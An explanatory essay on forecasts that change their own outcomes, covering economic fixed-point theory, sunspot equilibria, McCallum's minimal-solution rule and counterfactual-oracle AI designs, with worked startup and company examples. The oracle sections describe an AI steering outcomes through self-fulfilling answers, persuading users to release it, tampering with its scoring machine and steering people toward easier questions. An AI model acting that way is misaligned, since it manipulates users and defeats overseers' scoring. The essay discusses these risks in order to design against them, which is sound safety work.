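# What a fundamentals-only forecast means when the forecast itself changes the outcome

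## How publishing a forecast changes what there is to forecast

A fundamentals-only forecast uses only the underlying facts. For the price of wheat, these include acreage, weather and demand; for a bank, what it owns and owes; for a new company, its product and market. The forecast excludes rumour, mood and anything that would happen only because somebody had predicted it. An astronomer follows this rule automatically, because predicting an eclipse does not affect whether it happens. Forecasts about people are harder because growers, depositors and investors read them and act on them, so the forecast becomes one of the causes of the outcome.

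*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel 2026) retells an example that the philosopher Roger Buck used in 1963. An agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch so much land to other uses that the glut never arrives, and the price perhaps even rises a little. The forecast may have perfectly described where planting and demand were heading on the day it was announced, but it was wrong about the price at harvest. An economist who wants to report only the fundamentals has to decide whether they include the growers' reaction to the forecast.

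A forecast is performative when publishing it changes the probability of the event it forecasts. The reaction function g gives the probability of the event, g(p), after a forecast p is published. For the eclipse, g is flat because the probability is the same whatever the astronomer announces. The baseline is the probability of the event if nobody publishes a forecast. It has to be stated separately because g only covers published forecasts. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after publication, meaning that g(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of g.

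Once a forecast is published, nobody can observe the baseline, meaning what would have happened had the forecast stayed private. Harel therefore objects to definitions that compare a public forecast with this baseline, and proposes comparing the same theory's record before and after people came to believe it. That works for a wheat-price model that was accurate while unpublished and began to fail when growers started using it, but it is of little use for a single company that will succeed or fail only once.

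### Information, coordination and policy

Economic forecasts move prices, election forecasts affect turnout, and climate forecasts shape policies that alter later weather. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) opens with these examples, which involve different mechanisms.

In the wheat case, the economist had worked out from the fundamentals that a glut was coming. The forecast was useful to the growers because they had not known this.

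A forecast that a bank will fail can bring down a bank whose books were in order, because it gives depositors a common expectation to act on. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models a population of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, while depositors in a run are trackers, each withdrawing because they expect the others to withdraw. In the model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. The public forecast can determine which of several possible outcomes people bring about together.

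Sometimes an institution acts on the forecast as a matter of policy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes school districts in the United States that predict each pupil's chance of graduating and give extra help to pupils whose chance looks low. The schools want these low predictions to turn out wrong. By contrast, when a bank charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, the higher rate makes default more likely.

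Real cases combine these mechanisms. When a navigation service directs drivers away from a blocked main road after a concert, each driver learns something true about the traffic, but thousands of them learn it at the same moment and jam a side road.

Of these effects, coordination has the strongest case for being left out of a fundamentals-only forecast. If depositors run only because a forecast led each to expect the others to run, the state of the bank played no part in the result, and a forecaster who counts the run as a fact about the bank is reasoning in a circle. Economists draw a line close to this one, using a formal test of which variables count as fundamental.

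The effect of information is much harder to remove. The forecaster would have to describe growers who never learn of the glut, which isn't the world without the forecast if grain merchants would have told them anyway. With policy, whether to remove the effect depends on who is asking. A school deciding whom to help needs to know a pupil's chance without help, while the pupil's parents, who know the school will step in, want to know the chance with help. Both are reasonable questions about the pupil's real situation.

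The reaction function g cannot settle the matter, because it combines the effects of different mechanisms. Suppose a published forecast of 0.9 improves a company's prospects. Investors may have learned that the product was sound, or each may have expected the others to invest. The value of g(0.9) can be the same in both cases, so a definition that uses only g and the baseline cannot include the effects of information while excluding those of coordination. To separate them, the forecaster also needs an explanation of why people react as they do.

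### The 1954 results

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a public forecast could not be correct, at least in economics, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two replies from 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) examined prices, and Herbert Simon examined elections in which voters may flock to the predicted winner or to the underdog. They showed that if g(p), the probability of the event once forecast p is published, is continuous, then at least one forecast is self-consistent, meaning that g(p) = p. Continuity means that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the difference g(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1. A continuous quantity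 cannot get from one side of zero to the other without passing through it, so the difference must be zero for some forecast. It may be zero for several, and the theorem offers no way to choose among them.

Under the theorem, the forecaster must also know g to find the right number. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief has its own reaction function and its own self-consistent forecast. Harel adds that no one can write down g beforehand if people react in a way nobody had thought of, as when a physicist announces that an asteroid will strike in 100 days and an engineer responds by inventing a new technology. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found in a model of exchange under uncertainty that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved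 economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Continuity has drawn the most criticism. Harel collects the objections: a candidate in a town of ten voters can receive only eleven different shares of the vote, newspapers round their figures, and shoppers who accept a price of $39.99 balk at $40. The objection about whole votes is weaker when the forecast is a probability, because the chance of winning can vary smoothly even though votes cannot. Thresholds are a more serious problem, and they are common in policies. Suppose that a school helps every pupil whose forecast is below 0.5, and that a certain kind of pupil graduates with probability 0.8 if helped and 0.4 if not. No forecast for these pupils is self-consistent, because any forecast below 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.8 and any other forecast leads to 0.4.

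Perdomo shows that a forecaster doesn't need continuity if forecasts are drawn at random and only have to match outcomes on average. In the school example, the forecaster could announce 0.49 for a quarter of these pupils and 0.5 for the rest. Half of them would graduate (0.8 of the first group and 0.4 of the second), which is very close to the average forecast. But no pupil's forecast would be correct, and any check fine enough to separate 0.49 from 0.5 would reveal the errors. Perdomo also gives an efficient procedure for finding such forecasts from observed outcomes, which the 1954 papers lacked. The same analysis shows, however, that forecasts can pass demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

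### The startup forecast

An example with several self-consistent forecasts comes from Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, a study of AI systems that only answer questions. A founder asks such a system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it affects both how hard everyone works and how much money comes in. With no forecast, the chance of success is 0.4. With a published forecast p, it is

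g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36).

Everything after the first p is the error that publication creates. This error is zero when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, because one of the brackets is then zero, so those three forecasts are accurate once published. The last bracket is negative for every probability, so it adds no further solution.

| Published forecast | Chance of success afterwards |
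|---|---|
| none | 0.40 (the baseline) |
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

Publishing the baseline of 0.4, which looks like the natural forecast from fundamentals, lowers the startup's chance of success to about 0.31. At p = 0.4 the first three brackets are 0.3, −0.4 and −0.5, and their product is 0.06. The last bracket is about −1.53, so the error is about −0.09. The forecast was correct about what would have happened without publication, but it became false when the investors read it. Publishing 0.31 instead does not fix this, because the chance then falls to about 0.23. To keep the chance at 0.4, the forecaster would have to announce about 0.49, which is also false.

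Publishing a forecast of 0.4 does more harm than publishing nothing, even though 0.4 was the true chance. This may be because investors keep their private hopes when there is no forecast, whereas after publication each knows that all the others have seen odds worse than even. The formula is equally consistent with an explanation based on information and one based on coordination.

A forecaster who insists on a number that remains accurate once published has to choose from 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The product, the market and the founder are the same in all three cases, so the facts about the company don't determine which to choose, yet the founder's chance of success would be 10% if the forecaster published 0.1 and 90% if the forecaster published 0.9. Heitzig regards this freedom to choose as the real danger, because a capable forecasting system could learn to use it to bring about outcomes of its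 own. He proposes that the system report a range determined by a rule set in advance.

### Four questions for any definition

The startup example shows three differences between the baseline and self-consistency as meanings of "fundamentals-only". The baseline gives exactly one forecast, 0.4, while self-consistency gives three. All three self-consistent forecasts are true once published, and 0.4 is not. But only 0.4 describes the world without the forecast, since a founder who hears 0.9 learns nothing about how her company would have fared had she never asked.

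It also matters whether a system can be trained to give the answer. A machine-learning system learns to forecast by having its forecasts scored against outcomes, but once a forecast is published, developers can observe only the outcome that follows it. If the system announces 0.9 and the startup succeeds, its developers gain one piece of evidence about g(0.9) and none about g(0.4) or the baseline. Over many similar companies, a failure of self-consistency will appear in the records as a gap between forecasts and results. Developers can estimate the baseline from those records only if the forecasts for some of the companies stay unpublished.

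## The economists' rule: leave out every variable the model does not need

Economists needed a formal way to separate fundamentals from self-fulfilling expectations because their models treated everyone as a forecaster. Under rational expectations, which John Muth proposed in 1961, people's expectations match, on average, the outcomes that follow when people act on them. Heitzig identifies this as the same fixed point as a correct public forecast. It has the same weakness, because a model can have several fixed points, and some have infinitely many.

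### Sunspots

By the early 1980s the question had become political. Keynesians held that investors' moods, which Keynes called "animal spirits", made investment volatile and gave governments a reason to steady it. Rational expectations economists replied that fundamentals determine investment, so a stable environment would produce stable investment. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, turned this into a mathematical question. They defined an economy's fundamentals as its endowments (the goods people start with), preferences and production possibilities. A variable is intrinsic if it affects any of these and extrinsic if it affects none. They called extrinsic randomness "sunspots", although they conceded that real sunspots might be intrinsic, because the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons had thought they affected harvests.

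The model economy has two goods and no production. People dislike risk, agree on the odds of sunspots and know what prices will follow in either case. If everybody can trade before the sunspots appear, sunspots cannot change what anyone consumes. If they did, each person could instead consume the average of their two bundles in both cases. The economy has the same goods with or without sunspots, so it could supply these averages, and people who dislike risk would prefer them. But an equilibrium with complete markets leaves no such improvement available, so the original outcome could not have been an equilibrium.

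The argument fails once some people are born after the sunspots, because they had no chance to insure against them. In the simplest version, nobody can trade in advance, and the economy has two sets of prices at which supply equals demand. Rocks preserve a record of past sunspots, and people expect one set of prices if the record shows sunspots and the other if it does not. Either way, they turn out to be right. Cass and Shell call this a lottery over ordinary equilibria. In their appendix, they construct an economy that has only one equilibrium when everyone ignores sunspots and at least one more in which sunspots matter. So a forecaster who proves that the fundamentals allow only one outcome when everyone ignores sunspots has not proved that expectations cannot change the outcome.

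The effect of an irrelevant signal can also depend on who sees it. In the finite economy of *Correlated equilibria and sunspots* (1987), such a signal leads to prices outside the ordinary equilibria only if people observe it differently. In that economy, a forecast that everyone reads in the same words could at most determine which of the already possible outcomes occurs, but one leaked to a few traders could create new outcomes.

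### The minimal solution

Cass and Shell's definition sorts variables into two kinds, but a forecaster also needs a rule for choosing which solution to report. McCallum offered one in *On Non-Uniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* (1981), and the 1983 journal version became the standard reference.

Suppose that the price of an asset today is

y = 0.5E + x,

where E is the price that people expect tomorrow and x is a fact about the asset, such as its current earnings. The fact persists at rate 0.8, so tomorrow's x will on average be 0.8 times today's. Try a solution in which the price is always a fixed multiple of x, y = ax. People then expect 0.8ax tomorrow, and substituting this for E gives ax = 0.4ax + x. The multiple is therefore 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. If x is 3, the price is 5 and people expect 4 tomorrow. On average they are right, because x will average 2.4.

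The model has other solutions, in which the price also contains an extra amount b that people expect to double every day. Half of the 2b expected tomorrow is b, which justifies the extra b in today's price. With b = 2, the price today is 7 and people expect 8 tomorrow, 4 from the earnings and 4 from the extra amount, and again they are right on average. Economists call the extra amount a bubble, and nothing about the asset determines its size.

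McCallum rules it out by allowing the outcome to depend only on a minimal set of state variables. A set is minimal if dropping any variable from it would leave the model without a solution for some permitted values of its parameters. In the example, the set contains only x, and the minimal state variable solution is y = 1.67x. McCallum applied the same reasoning to a 1974 paper by Fischer Black, which had concluded that any initial rate of inflation could sustain itself forever, even with a constant money stock. McCallum replied that Black had let people's expectations depend on the previous period's price, which had no other role in the model. Without that dependence, the price level fluctuates around a constant.

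Sometimes yesterday does have a role. Change the equation to

y = 0.5E + 0.375y₋₁ + x,

where y₋₁ is yesterday's price. The minimal set now includes y₋₁, and the algebra permits two multiples for it, 0.5 and 1.5. Counting variables cannot separate them. McCallum therefore adds that the solution must stay minimal in every special case of the parameters. Let the coefficient 0.375 shrink to zero, so that yesterday's price drops out of the equation and ought to drop out of the solution. The multiple that started at 0.5 falls smoothly to 0, while the one that started at 1.5 rises to 2. Only 0.5 belongs to the fundamentals solution.

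Under this rule, a variable is a fundamental only if it does something in the model besides shape expectations. Past inflation is not a fundamental if the money stock is fixed, but it is one if the central bank uses it to set money growth. The same rule applies to forecasts. If a school gives extra help to pupils with low forecasts, a model of graduation must include the forecast because it determines who gets the help. The rule excludes a rumour about a sound bank, which matters to each depositor only because it may matter to the others. It therefore excludes much of what the previous section called coordination but keeps the effects of policy.

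### Is the minimal solution the right one?

Many economists choose among solutions by discarding any that explode. In the asset example this gives the same answer, since b doubles without end. McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, objects that economists often build a model to find out whether a policy would make the economy unstable, and they cannot learn this if they assume stability from the start. His own rule sometimes selects an explosive path, for instance when a central bank reacts too strongly to past inflation. He also rejects John Taylor's proposal to choose the path with the least variance, because no individual has a reason to bring that path about.

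In 1991, Kenneth Froot and Maurice Obstfeld found a gap in the rule by showing that a bubble can depend only on the fundamentals. In the asset example, if x shrinks by exactly a fifth each day, then x raised to the power of about −3.1 doubles each day. Adding that quantity to 1.67x gives a second solution that uses no variable except x. McCallum answered by restricting the rule to linear solutions of linear models, a restriction he said he had taken for granted in 1983. The restriction keeps the answer unique, but needing it means that leaving out unnecessary variables isn't enough to exclude a bubble.

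Other critics doubted that the rule added much to the usual stability conditions. *Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* argues that the rule and the conditions are structurally alike, and that where the conditions fail to give a unique bounded solution, McCallum's rule fails as well. Scarth, in *A note on non-uniqueness in rational expectations models*, accepts that the rule often needs restrictions on the parameters, but shows that in some cases the model's dynamics justify those restrictions more clearly than particular parameter values do.

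McCallum claimed less for the rule than its critics sometimes supposed. In the 1981 paper he wrote that it had no obvious basis in individual choice and would be out of place in a study of whether bubbles exist. By 1999 he was presenting it as a way to classify solutions, and he separately conjectured that real markets are generally free of bubbles. *The Unique Minimum State Variable RE Solution is E-Stable* (McCallum 2003) added some support for the conjecture by arguing that in well-formulated linear models, people who keep revising their forecasts can learn the minimal solution. Because that result is about models, a forecaster who publishes the minimal solution for a real market is still assuming that the people in it have the corresponding expectations.

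### Taking the public forecast away

A forecast of 1.67x still includes the influence of forecasts on the price. Expectations account for 40% of it, so when x is 3, they contribute 2 of the price of 5. The rule removes only the part of expectations that does not depend on x.

Suppose that people had been taking their expectations from a public forecaster, who now falls silent. The price depends on what they believe instead.

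| Belief without a public forecast | Price today | Price today if x = 3 | Expected tomorrow | Average price tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's price will be zero | x | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Tomorrow's price will equal today's | 2x | 6 | 6 | 4.8 |
| People work out the minimal solution | about 1.67x | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The last column assumes that people keep forming beliefs in the same way. Each row describes a world without a public forecast, and earnings are identical in all of them. "The price without the forecast" is therefore undefined until someone specifies the fallback belief. The economists' answer appears only in the last row, where people have worked out the forecast for themselves and publishing it changes nothing. The economists' fundamentals solution is thus a self-consistent forecast, and it matches the no-forecast baseline only if people would have reached it unaided.

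The startup's baseline of 0.4 also contains a fallback belief. Suppose that an opinion shared by all the investors has the same effect as a published forecast. The startup's chance would then be 0.4 only if they all believed it was about 0.49, and they would be wrong. Investors who knew the reaction function would not hold that belief, so on the economists' assumptions the chance could not stay at 0.4 even if nobody published a forecast.

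### The rule applied to the startup

The startup's self-consistent forecasts, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, depend only on the reaction function g. A forecaster who always announces 0.9 uses no more variables than one who always announces 0.1. Restricting forecasts to the minimal set of variables therefore rules out none of the three.

The rule does exclude a forecaster who announces 0.9 on even dates and 0.1 on odd ones. Such a forecaster would be accurate every time, so comparing forecasts with results would reveal nothing wrong. If many identical startups were divided equally between even and odd dates, half would succeed, but the date would have determined which ones, much as the rocks determined prices in Cass and Shell's example. Excluding the date removes one way to exercise the discretion that worries Heitzig, but the forecaster still has to choose a number.

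McCallum's further demand, that a solution remain valid as parameters shrink to zero, looks more promising. He stated it for linear models, and in 1999 McCallum noted that nobody had yet developed a general analysis for nonlinear ones. The startup's reaction function is nonlinear, so the following construction is an extension made here and not a result of his. Give the forecast a weight s between 0 and 1, and look for the p that solves

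p = (1 − s)0.4 + s g(p).

At s = 0 the solution is the baseline, and at s = 1 it is a self-consistent forecast. Raising s gradually and following the solution gives these values.

| Weight s on the forecast's effect | Solution p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

The path has no jumps, and it gives the equation's only solution until s reaches about 0.99. Two more solutions then appear near 0.85 and move apart to 0.8 and 0.9 as s increases. No continuous path links either of them to the case where the forecast has no influence, so the construction selects 0.1.

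The closest McCallum comes to the startup construction is his advice to an analyst who is unsure which solution is minimal. He suggests multiplying the coefficients on past variables by a number between 1 and 0 and watching how the candidate solutions move. The startup construction weakens the influence of the forecast instead of the past. The tracing procedure of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, from game theory, is more similar. Players begin by responding to a fixed guess about what the others will do. The weight then shifts gradually from the guess to the others' actual strategies, and the procedure selects the equilibrium at the end of the path. Harsanyi and Selten also gave a rule for deriving the initial guess from the game itself. The startup has no such rule, because nobody can calculate the baseline from g.

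This matters because the starting point can decide the answer. With the same reaction function, a baseline of 0.7 would still lead to 0.1, but a baseline of 0.85 would lead to 0.9. The construction gives the founder one number that is true once published, but somebody must first supply the baseline, and with it the fallback belief. Developers who wanted to train a system to give this answer would have to estimate both the baseline and the reaction function. Giving this answer also cuts the founder's chance from 0.4 to 0.1.

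### Farmer's belief function

The economist Roger Farmer disputes the premise that the other fundamentals should explain beliefs. When a model has several self-consistent outcomes, he adds a belief function, a rule for how people form expectations from what they observe. He treats this function as a fundamental, like preferences and technology. It determines which outcome occurs, and people's expectations still prove correct.

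In the startup example, the belief function might be that investors judge each new company by how the founder's last one did. They expect 0.9 if it did well and 0.1 if it failed, and whichever they expect comes true because they expect it. Suppose the earlier company's fate has no bearing on the new product, the market or the founder's ability. Under McCallum's rule it is then an extraneous variable, and a forecast that relies on it is not based on fundamentals. Farmer treats the investors' habit as a fact about the economy like any other, so a forecaster who left it out would be ignoring a fundamental.

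Farmer's case rests partly on the ability of such models to explain how asset prices behave. The abstract of his *Global Sunspots and Asset Prices in a Monetary Economy*, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, describes an economy with no shocks to fundamentals. Sunspots alone produce large and persistent swings in asset prices, bursts of volatility and a substantial premium on long-term bonds. These features of the data had been hard to explain with earlier models built on similar assumptions. This is evidence that self-fulfilling beliefs could produce the patterns, but a model with unobserved changes in fundamentals might produce them too. Farmer therefore needs a separate way to measure the belief function, such as asking investors what they expect before the outcomes are known. Otherwise an economist could explain any result by assuming the beliefs that would have led to it.

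Publishing a forecast can also change how investors form their beliefs. A forecaster might learn from years without published forecasts that investors judge founders by their last company, but investors may rely on a trusted forecast instead once they have one. If they do, their belief function just returns the forecast, so 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all possible again and the forecaster has to choose among them.

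## Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer: the counterfactual oracle

A forecaster could avoid choosing among the startup's three self-consistent forecasts by reporting the chance of success if no investor read the report, which is the baseline of 0.4. Developers can estimate that chance only if some forecasts stay unpublished. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed withholding a few answers at random. The paper called this design a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions.

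If an oracle's reward depends on what happens after people read its answer, it can get a higher reward by giving answers that change what people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke, whose motive was safety, assumed the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead users to release the system from its restrictions, and release would bring the highest reward available. They wanted a design under which even that answer would bring no reward.

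### Scoring only the hidden answers

Someone asks the system about a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and it gives an answer o. A random draw then decides whether people will see the answer. Usually they will, and the system receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally the answer is permanently hidden from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. In that case, an automatic process stores the answer, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the system according to how close the answer was.

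The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected reward for reporting the true average of F, provided that the report does not affect F. One such rule is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)². If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the expected reward under this rule is

−0.01 × [variance of F after an erasure + (average of F after an erasure − o)²].

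If o is erased, nobody reads it, so neither the variance nor the average of F depends on o. The system can only affect the squared difference, which it makes zero by answering with the average of F after an erasure. For a yes-or-no event such as the startup's success, that average is a probability.

The system gains nothing from a self-fulfilling answer, because such an answer comes true only if people read it, and the system earns zero whenever they do. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a system that forecasts that a share will be worthless within a week. Traders who trust the forecast may bankrupt the company, and a system scored on published forecasts then gets the full reward. With Armstrong and O'Rourke's scoring, the same forecast would earn nothing if published and a poor score if hidden, since the company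 would still be in business.

Everitt and colleagues show the difference in causal diagrams, where an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it influences. When developers score published forecasts, one arrow leads from the answer to the state of the world and another from that state to the reward, so the system can earn reward by changing the world. For the counterfactual oracle they draw a twin network, which Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994. This diagram places the actual world beside a counterfactual copy in which nobody reads the answer. The answer still influences the actual world, but the reward depends only on the answer and the state of the copy, so the system has no incentive to change the actual world.

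Nobody can observe the counterfactual copy, so a particular published answer can't be scored. Random erasure makes it possible to score the answers to other questions, the ones that were erased. Because the draw ignores both the question and the answer, the erased questions are a fair sample of all the questions, much as patients whose risk scores a hospital withholds at random are a fair sample of its patients.

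The design can also work without a reward. After Paul Christiano asked whether it needed one, Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, described a version for a system that predicts the next item in a series of observations. Before each erasure, the system receives a signal that nobody will see its prediction. Its task is always to give the best prediction assuming this signal has arrived. If no information leaks out, what happens after the signal is independent of the prediction.

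Armstrong adds that comparing this prediction with one made without the signal shows how far the forecast could influence the outcome. In the startup example, that measure is ambiguous because the prediction is 0.4 with the signal, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all be correct without it. The forecast's apparent effect could therefore be a decrease of 0.3 or an increase of 0.4 or 0.5.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains the design as a form of supervised learning, in which developers train a system on questions whose correct answers they obtained independently of it. A counterfactual oracle learns this way while it is in use, and each erasure selects a question for training. The draw has to come after the answer because, as Dai quotes Christiano as explaining, a system that cannot predict the draw cannot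 behave differently on the questions used for training. Old records cannot replace erasures because they contain no cases in which a draw hid an answer from the system that people would otherwise have read.

Dai thought that Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call the design safe. For example, the system might behave badly while it was still adjusting to new circumstances, or training might give it a different goal from the intended one. In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that the oracle might find a way to tamper with the physical machine that computes its score. A system that minimises its true error and one that minimises its recorded error behave identically until tampering becomes possible, so developers cannot tell from good scores which one they have. Dai had written that independent labels and a secure scoring machine would rule out such cheating,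 but he later added a note that he had changed his mind.

The reward argument also covers only one question at a time. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, considers an oracle that takes future rewards into account as well. Such an oracle could use its published answers to steer people towards easier questions. It would get no reward for the published answers, but some of its answers to the easier questions would be erased and score highly. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the system to treat each question as a separate episode.

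### The 26 companies

To show how a counterfactual oracle behaves when its forecasts affect the outcome, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast is erased and nobody sees it, company number i earns 26 − i, so these undisturbed profits run from 25 down to 0. If investors and consumers see the forecast, the company earns 70% of its undisturbed profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units and learned only from erased forecasts.

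Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted mean squared error against the number of erasures for hidden and published forecasts. The error falls to zero only for the hidden ones. More training cannot eliminate the error on published forecasts, because a network that has learned its task perfectly publishes each company's undisturbed profit, and the company then earns 1.3 times that amount. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the formula gives a mean squared error of about 19 for published forecasts, or a typical error of more than 4 when undisturbed profits average 12.5.

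Company 20 has an undisturbed profit of 6.

| Published forecast | Profit afterwards |
|---|---|
| none | 6 |
| 0 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 13.2 |

The trained oracle publishes a forecast of 6, and the company earns 7.8. Correcting the forecast to 7.8 would also be wrong, because publishing 7.8 would raise the profit to 8.88. Only a forecast of 10.5 would match the profit that results from publishing it, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Of that profit, 4.5 would exist only because of the forecast.

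Each company has exactly one self-consistent forecast, 1.75 times its undisturbed profit. Unlike in the startup example, each definition therefore gives a single answer, and the choice between them depends on what the reader wants to know. A supplier deciding how much credit to give company 20 needs a figure that will still be correct after publication. Someone comparing the underlying businesses needs the undisturbed figures, because publicity can make a weaker company earn more than a stronger one. Without a forecast, company 19 would earn 7 and company 20 would earn 6, but company 20 earns 7.8 after the oracle publishes its forecast.

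The case for erasure is stronger if the oracle has to pick a winner. Suppose someone asks which company will earn the most, and the oracle names one and publishes its undisturbed profit. If named, any company with an undisturbed profit of at least 20 would earn at least 26 and overtake company 1, which earns 25 if the oracle names another company. If developers scored published answers, the oracle could therefore name any of six companies and be right. The counterfactual oracle names company 1, which would have earned the most anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting such questions to an oracle whose answers people always read, because such an oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

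### A premise that the reader knows is false

Heitzig objects to asking how likely an event is on the assumption that nobody learns the answer. When the founder asked for a forecast, she already knew that she would read it and that the assumption would then be false. If her company's success depends on what she and her investors believe, the forecast of 0.4 is for a situation she isn't in.

The false assumption is useful, however, when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its forecasts to be self-defeating. Suppose that a bridge has a 30% chance of failing this winter if nobody repairs it and a 1% chance if somebody does. The owner will repair it only if the published risk is above 5%. As in the school example, no forecast is self-consistent. Nobody would repair the bridge without a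 forecast, so the counterfactual oracle publishes 30%. The owner then repairs the bridge, which lowers the risk to 1%.

The forecast assumes that nobody acts on this answer, but people may still act for other reasons. Suppose a routine inspection would find the fault 95% of the time and lead to a repair. The risk after an erasure is then only about 2%, so the oracle publishes 2%. An owner who thinks this figure describes the condition of the bridge alone might cancel the inspection, which would raise the risk to 30%. To learn the risk if nobody does anything, the owner has to include that condition in the question.

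*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes questions of both kinds, which may assume either that someone immediately deletes the system's output or that people take a specified action to reduce the risk. The paper also notes that if the imagined situation contradicts the system's training data, the conditional probability is undefined, and any number could appear valid.

Actual erasures avoid this problem for unread answers, because people sometimes do go without the answer and developers can see what follows. But erasures don't show what would happen if everyone left the bridge alone, unless people sometimes leave such bridges alone. Similarly, Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle can usefully forecast whether a treatment will work only if somebody tests it after an erasure.

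*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design, from the same research programme, that forecasts the effects of its own released answers. Heitzig also prefers this reading of the question, and deals separately with the fact that it can have several answers.

### What people do when an answer disappears

Erasing the forecast lets developers measure the outcome without first specifying what people would believe instead. Investors who receive no forecast act on whatever they actually believe, and developers train the oracle on the outcome.

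But the erasure may also affect those beliefs. If investors know that the founder asked for a forecast but never hear the answer, they may suspect that she is hiding bad news. The chance of success after an erasure equals the baseline only if people behave as they would have if nobody had asked. Announcing each erasure and explaining that it was random would remove one reason for suspicion, but the founder would still want an answer.

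The founder might ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the original oracle would then forecast a world in which people read the other oracle's answer. We can use the startup's reaction function to see how much this matters. Suppose that after every erasure the founder consults another counterfactual oracle, until she has none left, and that investors react to whatever answer she receives. For simplicity, this example ignores the small chance of two erasures in a row.

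| Backup oracles | Original oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| many | 0.10 |

With no backup, the oracle forecasts the baseline. With one backup, the original oracle predicts that investors will read the backup's forecast of 0.4 after the original is erased. That forecast would lower the chance of success to about 0.31, so the original oracle answers 0.31. Each additional backup applies the reaction function once more, and the answer approaches 0.1, one of the self-consistent forecasts the design was supposed to avoid. Every oracle in the series still scores well, because each correctly forecasts what follows its own erasure.

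Rubi and Johannes expect the same problem with a single oracle. People who want an answer will ask the question again in other words, or ask several smaller questions that together reveal it. Preventing this takes discipline, and the people whose answers are erased bear the burden. The oracle also learns slowly, because it learns nothing from the forecasts that people read. To estimate the baseline for companies like the startup with a standard error of five percentage points, developers need the outcomes of about 96 erased forecasts. If the draw erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle has to be asked about 9,600 questions.

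Holtman's variant shows people every answer. It learns a model of the world from experience and then builds a second model, the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would best predict events in the planning world and displays that answer in the real world.

In the real world, people never see a blank screen, so the system has no direct evidence of how they would react to one. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to a different question that told them nothing about the present one. This works if people react to a blank screen as they would to an irrelevant answer. A founder who asked about her company and received nothing might react differently, because she would still be looking for a forecast.

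### Three kinds of absence

A forecast made "as if nobody will read the answer" can refer to three different worlds: one where this answer goes unread, one where this forecaster does not exist, and one where nobody ever reads an answer from any forecaster of this kind. Rubi and Johannes show that the choice of world matters for both the answer and the training.

An erasure leaves only one answer unread. The oracle still exists, people know they can consult it, and its earlier answers have already influenced what they believe. If investors have relied on the oracle for years, the outcome after an erasure shows how they manage without one answer, which may differ from how they would judge companies if they had never had the oracle.

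If the oracle assumes that it does not exist, it predicts that people will build a replacement, because somebody asking it an important question is evidence that people want the answer. If the replacement has the same design, it also assumes that it does not exist and predicts that people will build another. Rubi and Johannes argue that the answers pass back along this chain until they reach a fixed point, which the original oracle reports.

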